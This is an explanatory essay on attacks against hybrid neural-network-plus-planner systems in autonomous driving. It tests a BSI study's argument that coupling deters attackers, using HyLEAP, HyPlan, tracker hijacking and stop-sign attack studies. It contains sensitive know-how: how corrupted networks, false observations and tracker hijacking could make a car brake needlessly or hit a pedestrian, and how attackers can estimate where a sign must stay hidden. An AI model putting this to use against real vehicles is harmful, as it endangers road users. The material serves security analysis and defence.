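# Security of hybrid learning-planning systems and the value of keeping their design secret

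## Learned modules, planners and the attacks made on them

A hybrid pipeline is an AI system in which a learned module and a rule-based planner or reasoner jointly produce the output. The learned module, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training. The planner chooses actions by explicit search, optimisation or rules. Much driving software has this form, as do the Go programs that combine a network with search and some robots that draft a plan with a language model and then check it against rules.

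Research on AI security has dealt mostly with neural networks on their own. In *Security of AI-Systems*, a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Müller, Vogt and colleagues (2022) described the security of hybrid systems as largely unexplored. They argued that the coupling itself deters attackers, who have to understand both parts and how they interact. Testing that argument requires defining some terms and describing how such a system works.

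### What the two parts do

Developers train a learned module on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples might be street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its output matches the marks. The network can then find pedestrians in new photographs. It may do this very well on average, but nobody can tell from its weights which images it will fail on.

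A planner starts from a description that people can read. Müller and colleagues describe classical planners as taking a domain model, which lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and a problem model, which gives a starting state and a goal. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. When it has incomplete information, for instance because a parked van hides a pedestrian, it can use probabilities over the possible situations to look for the course of action with the highest expected value. Many planners are simpler and consist of little more than if-then rules and thresholds.

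Designers combine learned modules with rule-based planners because a rule-based planner cannot use raw pixels and a network cannot guarantee that the car will stop at a red light. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, reported that industry mostly used modular designs because engineers can debug and interpret them more easily and can hard-code safety rules into them. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that teams can also develop each module separately.

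The same review explains the appeal of the opposite approach, end-to-end design, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Nobody has to work out the connections between modules, and training can optimise everything jointly. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that end-to-end designs served only for demonstration, but that is now out of date. The two approaches are also no longer clearly separate. Autoware, an open-source driving system, runs a rule-based planner by default, but according to Autoware's *Planning*, a learned module can produce the trajectory instead without changing the planning component's outputs.

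### One pedestrian, from camera to brakes

Modules exchange data with each other and with the outside through interfaces, meaning their inputs, outputs and internal messages. Autoware publishes its message formats, so it is possible to trace the data its modules exchange about one person, such as a woman walking towards a crossing as a car approaches.

The camera delivers an image, which is only a grid of colour values. The detector, a neural network, converts it into a list of objects, each with a class (here, pedestrian), a position and a size. Together these describe a labelled box. PIX Moving's *LiDAR Based Perception*, a guide to the laser-scanner version of this step, lists the same three items, and Autoware asks developers who add their own detector to publish the same type of message. Nothing in the message connects a box from one image to a box from the next, so at this point the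 system has no history of the pedestrian.

In Autoware, the tracker matches detections across successive frames, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. It outputs a track that records the object's position, size and motion, for example that pedestrian 17 is moving at 1.5 metres a second towards the road. The prediction module combines the track with a map and adds a predicted path, which in this case leads onto the crossing.

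The planner receives that path but not the image. It also receives the colours of the traffic lights, a grid of areas that the sensors cannot observe, and the positions of obstacle points that no detector has labelled. A person whom the detector misses may therefore still reach the planner as a cluster of unlabelled points.

A planner can decide whether to brake by comparing two times. The crossing module in an older version of Autoware finds the point where the paths of the car and the pedestrian would meet, and calculates how long each will take to reach it. If the two times are close, the module inserts a stop point into the car's path. If either the car or the pedestrian would get there much sooner, that one can pass first and the module plans no stop.

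As an invented example, suppose the car is 20 metres from the meeting point and travelling at 10 metres a second, while the woman is 3 metres from it and walking at 1.5 metres a second. Both would arrive in two seconds, so the planner inserts a stop point. If the tracker instead reports her speed as 0.5 metres a second, she appears to need six seconds, and the same rule lets the car go first. The only error is the speed passed across the interface to the planner. Her class and position are still correct, and the planner has followed its rule.

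Other rules react differently to the same error. An Autoware tutorial describes a simpler rule for crossings without traffic lights, in which the car slows, stops once and waits a few seconds if a pedestrian is anywhere on the crossing, whatever their speed. Under that rule, a wrong speed would not matter once the pedestrian had stepped onto the crossing, though a missing box still could. Other Autoware settings control how far from the predicted collision the car should preferably stop and how hard it may brake to do so. If stopping at the preferred point would require harder braking, the module moves that point.

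A control module then turns the planned trajectory into braking, throttle and steering. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls perception (detection and tracking) the foundation of the pipeline, since planning and control cannot work properly without it.

### Sequential and entangled pipelines

The data about the woman moved in one direction, from detector to tracker to prediction to planner. Müller and colleagues call this kind of pipeline sequential. The car's braking does change the next camera image, but the pipeline still counts as sequential because the definition covers only the data that modules send each other.

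In an entangled pipeline, each module passes information to the other. The BSI study's main example is HyLEAP, a research system whose planner sends possible future states to a network, which estimates how good each one is. Go programs that combine learning with search depend on a similar exchange. A system may also be entangled in training, when the network learns from the planner's output, but sequential in operation. An attacker who interferes with its training then faces a different structure from one who attacks it in operation.

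### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack makes a system act wrongly by changing the input it receives in operation, without altering the system itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a well-known demonstration in which black and white stickers on road signs misled an image classifier. A similar attack on the pedestrian detector would use clothing printed with a pattern that stops the network from producing a box around the wearer. Shen and colleagues list attacks that use clothes, posters and camouflage on vehicles, and others that shine laser light into the sensors.

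In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, or the rewards from which a system learns, so that the trained system misbehaves later, in some cases only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker must be able to influence the training. The cases they document involve systems that kept learning after release, including Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day. A planner with hand-written rules has no training data to poison, but an attacker who gains access to the rules can alter them directly.

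Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its outputs or its hardware, for example from a chip's electromagnetic signals. It need not change the target. Vassilev and colleagues note that it is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who has the model can prepare an evasion attack with much better information.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows beforehand. In a white-box attack, the attacker is assumed to know the whole system, including the network's design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the network's architecture but not its weights. Authors draw the line between grey-box and black-box differently. Some attacks require the network's confidence scores, which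 show how strongly its output favours "pedestrian", for instance, over the alternatives. The NIST taxonomy classifies these attacks as black-box, while Shen and colleagues classify them as grey-box, so tallies of black-box attacks from different surveys are not directly comparable.

An attacker without inside knowledge can query the target repeatedly and adjust the input according to the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also build or borrow a surrogate model to stand in for the unseen target, and prepare the attack on that. An attack transfers when it is prepared on one system and succeeds against another. An adaptive attack is tailored to the particular defence it faces, so the attacker must know how that defence works.

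An attack that fools the detector does not necessarily make the car hit somebody. It succeeds at component level if one module gives a wrong output, and at system level if the whole system does something wrong. If the detector misses a person in a single image, that person's track may survive, because tracking can tolerate a missed detection. Missing an object a long way ahead may not matter either, if the detector finds it again in time for the car to brake. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that some attacks fool a model without affecting the vehicle, and identifies a lack of research into why. Only about a quarter of the works that Shen and colleagues surveyed measured effects on the vehicle's behaviour, and for camera-based object detection the share was 7.4 per cent. Many published success rates therefore apply only to the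 detector, and the rate for the whole car could be a good deal lower.

### What an attack costs

The effort an attack takes has several separate parts. Müller and colleagues describe attacks using a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency template that has separate entries for prerequisites, skill or knowledge, and resources such as tools and time. The NIST taxonomy separates an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's access, and treats the number of queries as a separate difficulty. Together, the template and the taxonomy suggest the following breakdown.

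| Cost | What it covers | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts about the system | Which detector the car uses, and how the crossing rule works |
| Skill | The ability to turn those facts into an attack | Designing a pattern that still works at an angle or in poor light |
| Access | Contact with the system, its data or its surroundings | A place beside the crossing, or a way into the training data |
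| Queries | Trial inputs whose results the attacker can observe | Test images for the detector |
| Computation | Processing needed for preparation | Training a surrogate model |
| Time | Preparation, and how long the attack must last | Weeks of work, then a few seconds in front of the camera |

A design change can make one part of an attack harder and another easier. Suppose a manufacturer replaces its own pedestrian detector with a larger, publicly available one that is harder to fool. Finding a pattern that fools it takes more computation, but the attacker no longer needs to query the car's detector, because anyone can download the same model and test patterns on a copy. Whether the attack is harder overall depends on whether the attacker was limited more by computation or by access to the detector.

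The attacker's goal matters too. A rule that stops the car whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle makes a collision harder to cause, because the attacker has to hide a pedestrian from both. But it also makes the car easier to strand, because one false obstacle in the weaker sensor is enough to stop it. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that use a false obstacle or a permanent red light to strand a car on the road for a prolonged time.

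A designer can try to make it harder for attackers to learn what they need by keeping the system's design secret. Relying on the attacker's ignorance in this way is called security through obscurity. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except a replaceable key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883 for military ciphers, where an enemy might well capture the equipment but the army could issue new keys.

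## The argument that a hybrid design protects itself

The BSI commissioned its 2022 study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). DFKI's *BSI_SiKI2*, a short project description, describes the task as analysing how far, and under what conditions, hybrid methods might be more secure than methods with no rule-based part. The BSI published it as the last of three studies on AI security, after two on neural networks alone. According to the BSI's *Project P464*, the agency uses all three in consulting and in developing criteria for evaluating AI systems. A claim in the study about what deters attackers could therefore affect how the agency judges real products.

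Müller and colleagues discuss several kinds of hybrid system, but they develop their case for planners mainly using HyLEAP. Whether that case holds depends on which numbers HyLEAP's network and planner exchange and how the planner uses them.

### How HyLEAP chooses an action

*Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars* (Pusse and Klusch, 2019) presented HyLEAP, a system designed to drive a simulated car to a goal quickly without hitting pedestrians. A separate path planner sets the steering. The rest of the system repeatedly decides whether to speed up by 5 km/h, slow down by 5 km/h or keep the same speed. Müller and colleagues put HyLEAP in the same class as the Go program AlphaGo.

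The simulator supplies the exact position of every visible pedestrian within 50 metres, but not where each person intends to go. The planner therefore assigns probabilities to those intentions, such as crossing the road or walking on along the pavement, and these probabilities together form its belief. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (the "POMDP" of the paper's title). A scoring rule defines good driving. The car gains 1,000 points for reaching the goal, loses 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and loses 500 for a near miss, with small deductions for steering, for changing speed and for each step before it reaches the goal. The rule multiplies rewards and penalties by 0.98 for every step into the future, so later ones count for less.

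At each decision the system goes through the following steps.

1. The planner starts a tree with the current belief at its root. It adds a branch for each possible action, then for each thing the car might observe next, and continues in this way several steps ahead.
2. When the tree reaches a new end point (a leaf), the planner sends the network a description of it. This includes a small image of a map with the car's past and planned path drawn on it. The network returns one number, its estimate of the score the car can expect from there. The planner uses this number as an upper bound, meaning the most that this branch could bring.
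3. The planner calculates a lower bound, meaning the least that the branch should bring, with a hand-written rule. The rule counts the steps until car and pedestrian would collide if they moved towards each other. A collision further in the future gives a less negative bound.
4. The planner passes both bounds back up the tree, so that each of the actions at the root has a lower and an upper bound.
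5. It extends the tree further, with the upper bounds as a guide to where the search is worthwhile, until the bounds at the root are close enough together or time runs out.
6. The car executes the action with the highest lower bound. The planner then discards the tree and begins again with the next observation.

HyLEAP's pipeline is entangled in training as well as in operation. After each simulated scene, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the score the car achieved and its preferred actions closer to the planner's.

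HyLEAP, which couples a network with a planner, was the safest of the tested methods in five of nine accident scenarios. Across all test scenes, however, it crashed in 3.01 per cent, compared with 2.95 per cent for the planner alone and 3.88 per cent for the network alone. HyLEAP had never driven a real vehicle when Müller and colleagues wrote their study.

### Six kinds of attack

Müller and colleagues classify attacks on hybrid systems by type (manipulation or theft) and by target (the system's model, input or output). The model includes the network's weights and the planner's tree, bounds and rules. They assume that the system has an interface through which someone with access can read and change all of these, except that nobody can change the network after training ends.

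An attacker can manipulate the planner directly, by editing its bounds, or indirectly, by corrupting the network so that it later sends the planner bad estimates.

| Attack | How it could work on HyLEAP | Knowledge the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the model | Change the network's weights during training or the planner's bounds, or mislead one module through the other | How the planner searches and tracks its belief, and how the network's estimates enter the search |
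| Manipulate the input | Supply false pedestrian positions or, in training, false rewards | How the planner produces its share of the network's input, if the network is the target |
| Manipulate the output | Replace the chosen action before the car executes it, or corrupt the estimates behind it | For a replacement, how to reach the output; for an indirect attack, how the modules interact |
| Steal the model | Copy it, or build a surrogate for the network | How to intercept the data or misuse the interface; for a surrogate, the network's inputs and outputs |
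| Steal the input | Copy observations or rewards on their way in | How to intercept the data or misuse the interface |
| Steal the output | Record the chosen actions | How to intercept the data or misuse the interface |

The knowledge an attacker needs varies greatly. Müller and colleagues consider indirect attacks on the models of entangled pipelines the most demanding, because the attacker must work out how one module's altered output will affect the other. They expect slightly less effort for a system such as TAMER*, where advice passes only from the network to the planner after training.

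Replacing the output takes the least knowledge of the AI. An attacker who can change "brake" to "accelerate" on its way to the car's controls does not even need to know that the car contains a network. The only difficulty is gaining access, and the usual protections against that are authentication and encryption. Müller and colleagues recommend both, and add that no hybrid system available at the time had an interface secured in this way.

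### A corrupted estimate and a corrupted bound

The network and the planner's hand-written rule differ in their influence over the car. In an invented example, a woman is halfway across the road. The car will pass safely behind her if it keeps its speed, hit her if it accelerates, and wait unnecessarily if it brakes.

Suppose the car and pedestrian are moving towards each other, and the hand-written rule gives 2 steps to a collision if the car accelerates, 5 if it keeps its speed and 25 if it brakes. Discounting the 1,000-point penalty by a factor of 0.98 per step gives starting lower bounds of about −960, −900 and −600. The network's estimates, which serve as upper bounds, are 200 for accelerating, 800 for keeping speed and 600 for braking.

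The planner first explores keeping speed, because that action has the highest upper bound. The search finds a safe way to the goal and raises the action's lower bound to 700. Braking has an upper bound of 600, so the search stops and the car keeps its speed.

Suppose an attacker has corrupted the network so that it rates keeping speed at 100 instead of 800. The planner explores braking instead and raises its lower bound to 500. It never explores keeping speed in depth, so that option's lower bound stays at −900 and the car brakes.

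The attacker could also have reversed the rewards in training, so that the network learned to rate crashes highly. It gives accelerating a value of 950, and the planner searches that branch. But every future the planner simulates there contains a collision, so the lower bound stays at −960. If time runs out before the planner explores anything else, braking has the highest lower bound and the car brakes again.

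To make the car hit the woman, the attacker must also change the lower bound. If the attacker tampers with the hand-written rule so that it sets the bound for accelerating to 800, the planner selects accelerating.

| Case | Lower bound: accelerate | Lower bound: keep speed | Lower bound: brake | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −960 | 700 | −600 | Keeps speed |
| Network underrates keeping speed | −960 | −900 | 500 | Brakes needlessly |
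| Network overrates accelerating | −960 | −900 | −600 | Brakes needlessly |
| Network overrates accelerating and attacker changes its lower bound | 800 | −900 | −600 | Hits the woman |

Müller and colleagues reach the same conclusion without giving numbers. They expect a network trained on reversed rewards to make HyLEAP drive conservatively, and no less safely than the planner would on its own, unless the attacker also changes the lower bound and the planner's default policy. The hand-written rule probably explains why the errors tend to make the car drive too cautiously. It treats an early collision as worse than a late one, so the bounds favour slowing down where the planner has not searched.

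This protection has limits. The planner on its own still crashed in almost 3 per cent of Pusse and Klusch's test scenes. An attacker who wants to strand the car would also benefit from a needless stop.

### From required knowledge to fewer attacks

The argument that the coupling deters attackers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A targeted attack on a hybrid pipeline requires knowledge of both modules and of how they depend on each other.
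2. That knowledge is hard to get.
3. Attacks are therefore less likely.

Müller and colleagues do not set out the argument in this form. They state the first premise several times about hybrid systems, usually with a qualification such as "in many cases". They write that the "comparatively immense" knowledge and skill an attacker needs against HyLEAP might count as an "inherent mitigation". The second premise and the conclusion come from a passage in their closing summary about symbolic (rule-based) methods, such as planners. There they argue that attackers can seldom obtain details of a deployed system, which makes an attack less likely. Applying that passage to hybrids is reasonable because a hybrid pipeline contains a rule-based part, but Müller and colleagues say only that attacks on hybrids take more skill and knowledge.

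The study's chapter on hybrid systems does not appear to use the word "obscurity" either. Describing the argument as security through obscurity is an interpretation, and it fits the second premise much better than the first. If a manufacturer published everything about its system, an attacker would no longer have to discover how the modules interact, but would still have to find an input that passes through both of them and causes a crash. That could take considerable skill and computing time.

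HyLEAP gives the first premise some support. The only images its network receives are simplified maps from the planner's side of the system, not camera images, so a pattern printed on a coat cannot reach it. To mislead the network from the street, an attacker would have to arrange a scene that produces a map the network misjudges. This requires an understanding of both modules and would remain difficult even with the source code.

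HyLEAP is a counterexample to the second premise. Pusse and Klusch published all their source code and test scenes, so anyone can study how its modules interact, run the system and rehearse attacks on a copy. A car manufacturer would presumably publish much less, so the premise could still be true of commercial systems, but HyLEAP, the study's main example, provides no evidence for it.

The conclusion also depends on attackers having no easier route to the same result. If they have one, making another route harder does not reduce the number of successful attacks. Müller and colleagues describe several easier routes.

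### Routes that need less knowledge

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the additional components and connections in a hybrid pipeline give attackers more targets than either of its parts would alone, and that attackers may simply choose the most vulnerable component. Their example is CriSGen, a system that generates dangerous traffic scenes to train a driving program. It consists of several programs that pass intermediate results to each other, partly as files on a shared drive. An attacker with access to the drive would need detailed knowledge to alter the formal models usefully. But Müller and colleagues think the same attacker could easily change a file of numerical constraints so that it still looked valid and produced useless scenes.

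Müller and colleagues exclude "brute force" attacks from their argument, meaning trial-and-error manipulation by someone who only wants to disrupt the system. They also count replacing the whole network with a malicious one at the end of training as brute force. This attacker needs access at the right moment and a suitable substitute, but does not have to trace how the original network's estimates affected the planner. In the invented example, though, a bad network alone only made the car brake, so the replacement would disrupt HyLEAP more reliably than it would cause a collision.

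Attackers can also do without inside information or guess it. In what Müller and colleagues call an oracle attack, the attacker only observes the system's inputs and outputs. They say such attacks are always possible, on hybrid systems as on any other AI. They also concede that an attacker may be able to infer the necessary knowledge from the application. If nearly all developers working on a certain problem start from the same few standard models, an attacker can guess which one a product contains. In either case the second premise fails for the network, though the planner's settings may remain unknown.

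The most damaging concession for HyLEAP concerns false observations. Müller and colleagues describe an attacker who changes only the planner's observations of its surroundings, for example by deleting a pedestrian or marking the pavement as drivable. The system then acts on those observations without further intervention from the attacker.

In the invented example, the attacker would delete the woman from the car's observations. Without her, the hand-written rule would no longer give accelerating a starting lower bound of −960. The planner would correctly calculate that accelerating is the fastest way to the goal, and the car would hit her. The attacker would not need to tamper with the lower bound directly, as in the earlier attack, because the planner calculates that bound from the observations, and a false observation corrupts it without any change to the planner.

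Müller and colleagues still expect this attack to take a lot of learning, because the attacker has to know how to supply false observations to the planner through HyLEAP's interface and how the settings of the two modules depend on each other. That seems plausible for an attacker who tampers with internal messages, but less so for one standing in the street. HyLEAP takes exact positions from its simulator, whereas a real car would need a detector. An attacker who knows how to fool that detector may be able to remove a pedestrian from the planner's observations without knowing anything about the tree, the bounds or the second network behind it.

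Müller and colleagues also seem to rule this out in the study when they write that nobody can make a planner produce unintended plans by changing its input while leaving its internal model unchanged. This is true by definition, because they count the planner's input as part of its internal model. Under that definition, deleting the pedestrian manipulates the model, but what the attack is called doesn't change how the car behaves.

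### Whether the planner limits the damage

Müller and colleagues give two accounts of how a planner responds to a corrupted network that are hard to reconcile. They write that when HyLEAP is used in traffic, the planner's processing helps limit the effect of the corruption to overcautious driving. But when they summarize the class of systems that includes HyLEAP, they write that the planner neither detects nor mitigates attacks on the network. They conclude that such systems appear no more robust than deep learning, except that a targeted attack takes more effort.

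For HyLEAP, the first account is better supported. The planner does not detect problems in the network, but it reduces their effect because it chooses using a lower bound that the network cannot set. The second account fits pipelines in which the network supplies the facts the planner relies on. A planner that gets pedestrian positions from a neural detector has no lower bound independent of the detector, and its calculations will be wrong whenever the positions are.

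Secrecy is more valuable if the planner does nothing about a corrupted network, because the only remaining protection is the effort an attack requires, and knowing the design reduces that effort. If the planner limits the damage through an independent bound, even an attacker who knows the whole design cannot cause a crash by corrupting the network alone. The defender must then protect access to the bound and to the observations from which the planner calculates it.

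Müller and colleagues also suggest that a rule-based module could detect attacks by checking the network's output against general knowledge, such as the fact that stop signs do not belong on motorways. In 2022 they found that hybrid systems did not yet include such checks.

### What researchers have tested

Müller and colleagues did not measure the effort any of these attacks takes. They present their findings as hypotheses, most of which still need detailed evidence, and describe the attacks on symbolic methods as mostly hypothetical. They recommend building an experimental system for testing specific attacks on both modules. They also warn that testing robustness to ordinary disturbances, such as a change in weather, cannot replace a security test, even though they expect the two kinds of robustness to be correlated.

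A direct test of the first premise would be to attack the same network by itself and inside HyLEAP, and compare the knowledge, queries and time required. The BSI later proposed similar work in *Cybersicherheitsaspekte im neuroexpliziten KI-System HyLEAP*, an undated call for a master's thesis. The call proposes building a test environment and trying out attacks and defences, and its suggested aims include a systematic analysis of how the hybrid architecture strengthens or weakens security. The BSI, which published the 2022 study, thus treated it as an open question whether coupling helps at all. No published thesis from this call has been found.

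The call names Matthias Klusch of DFKI as one of its two contacts. He co-authored HyLEAP, its successor HyPlan, and the BSI study. Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025) described HyPlan in a preprint, and Pfaffmann and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium.

HyPlan adds a module that predicts where pedestrians will walk, and it reduces the time spent on planning. Pfaffmann and colleagues evaluated it in a driving simulator with about 23,000 scenes of pedestrians crossing the road, using half for testing and the rest for training and calibration. HyPlan crashed in 12.4 per cent of the test scenes, HyLEAP in 13.3 per cent and a planner without a network in 18.4 per cent. These scenes differ from those of 2019, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier 3 per cent. HyPlan also had fewer near misses than HyLEAP and took about 160 milliseconds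 per decision, compared with HyLEAP's 226, but it drove more cautiously and reached its goal later.

None of these tests involved an attacker. The pedestrians moved in ways that accident statistics suggest are dangerous, but nobody chose their movements to exploit a weakness in the network. Like HyLEAP, HyPlan received exact positions, so the tests did not cover detection errors either. The results show that HyPlan is safer in difficult traffic than the systems it was compared with, but they do not measure how hard it is to attack. HyPlan is also open source, so it gives the second premise no more support than HyLEAP does.

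One change in HyPlan could even weaken the protection that the lower bound gave HyLEAP. During training, HyPlan uses a hand-written lower bound like HyLEAP's. In operation, it mixes the network's estimate into that bound according to how confident the network is:

*lower bound = (1 − c) × hand-written bound + c × network's estimate*

Here *c* is a confidence value between 0 and 1. HyPlan computes it by running the network ten times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the estimates vary. When they vary little, confidence is high and the two bounds move close together, which lets the planner save time by stopping its search earlier.

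In the invented example, the corrupted network's estimate for accelerating was 950, while the hand-written bound was −960. With a confidence of 0.9, the new lower bound is 0.1 × (−960) + 0.9 × 950 = 759. At the same confidence, the initial lower bounds are 630 for keeping speed and 480 for braking. If the planner stops there and again picks the highest lower bound, the car accelerates into the woman. In HyLEAP, the same corrupted estimate only made the car brake. With a confidence of 0.2, the lower bound for accelerating would be −578, far below the upper bound of 950, so the planner would have reason to keep searching and could still find the collision.

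Pfaffmann and colleagues mention cases in which the network gives a high value, with high confidence, to a situation that would end in a collision even if the car braked continuously. To make such cases rarer, they calibrate the network's estimates and confidence on a separate set of scenes. Without calibration, the planner stopped searching too early, and that version was the fastest and least safe they tried. But the calibration scenes came from the same collection of simulated traffic as the other scenes. An attacker would look for situations in which the calibrated confidence is still too high, and Pfaffmann and colleagues did not test how hard those are to find.

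## How tracking and planning rules in driving systems change an attack

Müller and colleagues gave no measurements for their first premise, that an attacker needs to know both modules and how they interact. Researchers in driving security have tested something close to it on sequential pipelines. Some attacked the detector and recorded how often it failed and how often the car then did something wrong. If the coupling makes attacks harder, the car should go wrong much less often than the detector fails, and an attacker who wants more of those failures to affect the car should have to learn something about the tracker or the planner.

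### How a tracker bridges missed detections

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the kind of tracker that most driving systems use. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. When a new image arrives, it predicts where each object should be, compares these predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, and pairs those that overlap most. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so two equal boxes shifted sideways by a third of their width score 0.5. The tracker then uses the new box to correct the object's stored position and velocity. This cycle of prediction and correction is called a Kalman filter, and one of its settings determines how much weight a new detection gets relative to the prediction.

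Two thresholds, H and R, control when tracks begin and end. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, which filters out false alarms that last a frame or two. It deletes a track only after R consecutive frames without a matching box. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues cite recommended values of 6 for H and 60 for R.

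Suppose the detector loses the woman from the earlier example for ten frames, a third of a second. Her track continues at 1.5 metres a second, so the planner receives a position half a metre further on, close to her true position. With R at 60, the track would last two seconds without a detection. In that example the car is also two seconds from the point where their paths meet, so even a pattern that hid her completely from then on would leave her track in place until the car arrived.

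### The odds of a long run of misses

An attacker who simply hides an object from the detector therefore has to fool R frames in a row. If the attack fools each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent of each other, one run of R frames succeeds with probability *p* multiplied by itself R times:

*P(track dropped) = p^R*

| Chance of fooling one frame | Run of 5 frames | Run of 60 frames |
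|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 55% |

An attack that fools the detector nine times out of ten would count as very strong at component level, but with R at 60 it would almost never remove the object from the planner's input. The protection depends heavily on R. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values than recommended, and they also tested R at 5, where the same attack succeeds more often than not.

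Jia and colleagues state that a detector-only attack needs a success rate above 98 per cent. That figure is 59 divided by 60, and above it an attacker can expect fewer than one failure in 60 frames. At that rate, a single run of 60 frames still fails about two times in three. A longer approach helps the attacker because the run can start at several points. Over four seconds (120 frames), the chance of at least one successful run of 60 rises to about 1.3 per cent for an attack that fools 90 per cent of frames, and to about 65 per cent for one that fools 98 per cent.

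These figures all assume that frames are independent, but two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and a reflection that spoils it will spoil several frames together. Two patterns with the same average success rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they erase the track. For example, a pattern that fools every frame on nine approaches out of ten, and none on the tenth, erases the track nine times out of ten, while one that fails on every tenth frame never erases it, although both fool 90 per cent of frames on average.

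### Turning the tracker's rules against it

Jia and colleagues also showed how an attacker can avoid needing a long run, using an attack they call tracker hijacking. A pattern on a vehicle makes the detector lose the true box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted one enough for the tracker to pair them. The tracker then adjusts its estimate of the vehicle's velocity to fit the false position, and its next predictions drift away from the real vehicle. When the detector recovers, the true box may be too far from the prediction to match. The real vehicle then has no track until the detector has found it in H frames, while the false track can persist for up to R frames.

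They tested this with the widely used detector YOLOv3 on 20 short video clips, hand-picked from 100 randomly sampled driving clips. In half the clips, the attack tried to make a parked car seem to pull out into the road, and in the other half, to make a car ahead seem to move out of the way. It needed to fool the detector for two or three consecutive frames on average. One frame was enough in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave to new detections, and with three frames the attack succeeded nearly every time. An attack that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time unless it could fool the detector for R frames in a row.

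In these tests, knowledge of the tracker cut the number of frames an attacker had to fool from 60 to about three. That supports the first premise, because the attacker needed to understand the tracker as well as the detector. But the attacker did not need very specific knowledge. The number of frames stayed at two or three whatever the values of R and H, so an attacker would not need to know them. The attacker did need to know that the tracker paired boxes by overlap. Jia and colleagues chose that method because it was the most common, and because both Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, used it.

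They also did not measure how the car would respond. They altered recorded video digitally and counted an attack as successful if the true box no longer matched any existing track afterwards. With the recommended settings, a false vehicle could remain in the planner's input for two seconds, but a real one would be missing for only 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 10 metres a second travels 2 metres. An unnecessary emergency stop therefore seems much easier to cause than a collision with the vehicle ahead, although Jia and colleagues warn of both.

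*F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) also notes that fooling a detector usually takes many successive frames, while attacks on the matching step need fewer frames but may have to be tailored to one particular tracker.

### Stop signs the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, extended the measurement to the car's behaviour. They selected published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors, printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the roadside while approaching from 45 metres to 4 metres. They ran the film through four detectors and calculated how often each found the sign at each distance. They then used these rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and a standard controller drove the car towards a stop sign at 25, 30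 and 35 miles an hour.

The attacks hid the sign in 5.2 to 71.2 per cent of cases, averaged over all distances, but none of them ever made the car cross the stop line. Each attack was run 30 times, ten at each of three speeds. With that many runs, a true crossing rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed, but one near 71 per cent could not.

The car stopped because the tracker always had a track of the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which was about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour. One of the attacks on YOLOv3 cut the detection rate from 80 to 38 per cent between 20 and 25 metres. But between 15 and 20 metres, where the car still had room to stop, the detector found the sign in 90 per cent of frames.

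The highest component-level figure also overstates what the attack did. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, was already old by 2023 and could not find even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. The average of 71.2 per cent includes those distances, so it counts signs that the detector would have missed anyway. Averaging Wang and colleagues' published detection rates for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66 per cent, so the altered sign raised the miss rate by only about five percentage points. Part of the gap between component and system level in this case therefore comes from how the component-level rate was calculated, rather than from the tracker and planner.

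Wang and colleagues' simulator dropped detections at random within each distance range, which assumes that misses are independent. If real misses come in clusters, long runs of misses would be more common than in the simulation, and some attacks that failed there might have succeeded. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild several attacks because the original code was not available. The weakest result, 5.2 per cent, came from signs whose images the original researchers had supplied, but the detector may have differed from the one the signs were designed for.

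Wang and colleagues identified two faults in the earlier attacks. The designers had made their patterns for sign sizes that differ from those a camera records on a real approach, and had not considered how the vehicle brakes or what the rest of the system does with a detection. A redesign called SysAdv corrects both faults and can be combined with existing attack methods. It raised the violation rate by around 70 per cent, which presumably means 70 percentage points, since the original attacks had caused no violations.

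The attacker again had to take the whole system into account, as the first premise implies, but much of the additional knowledge was ordinary physics. A braking distance of 15 metres at 30 miles an hour implies a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, which gives braking distances of roughly 10 metres at 25 miles an hour and 20 metres at 35. Anyone who knows the speed limit can therefore estimate where the sign has to stay hidden, without access to the manufacturer's software.

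### Commercial systems that store the signs they find

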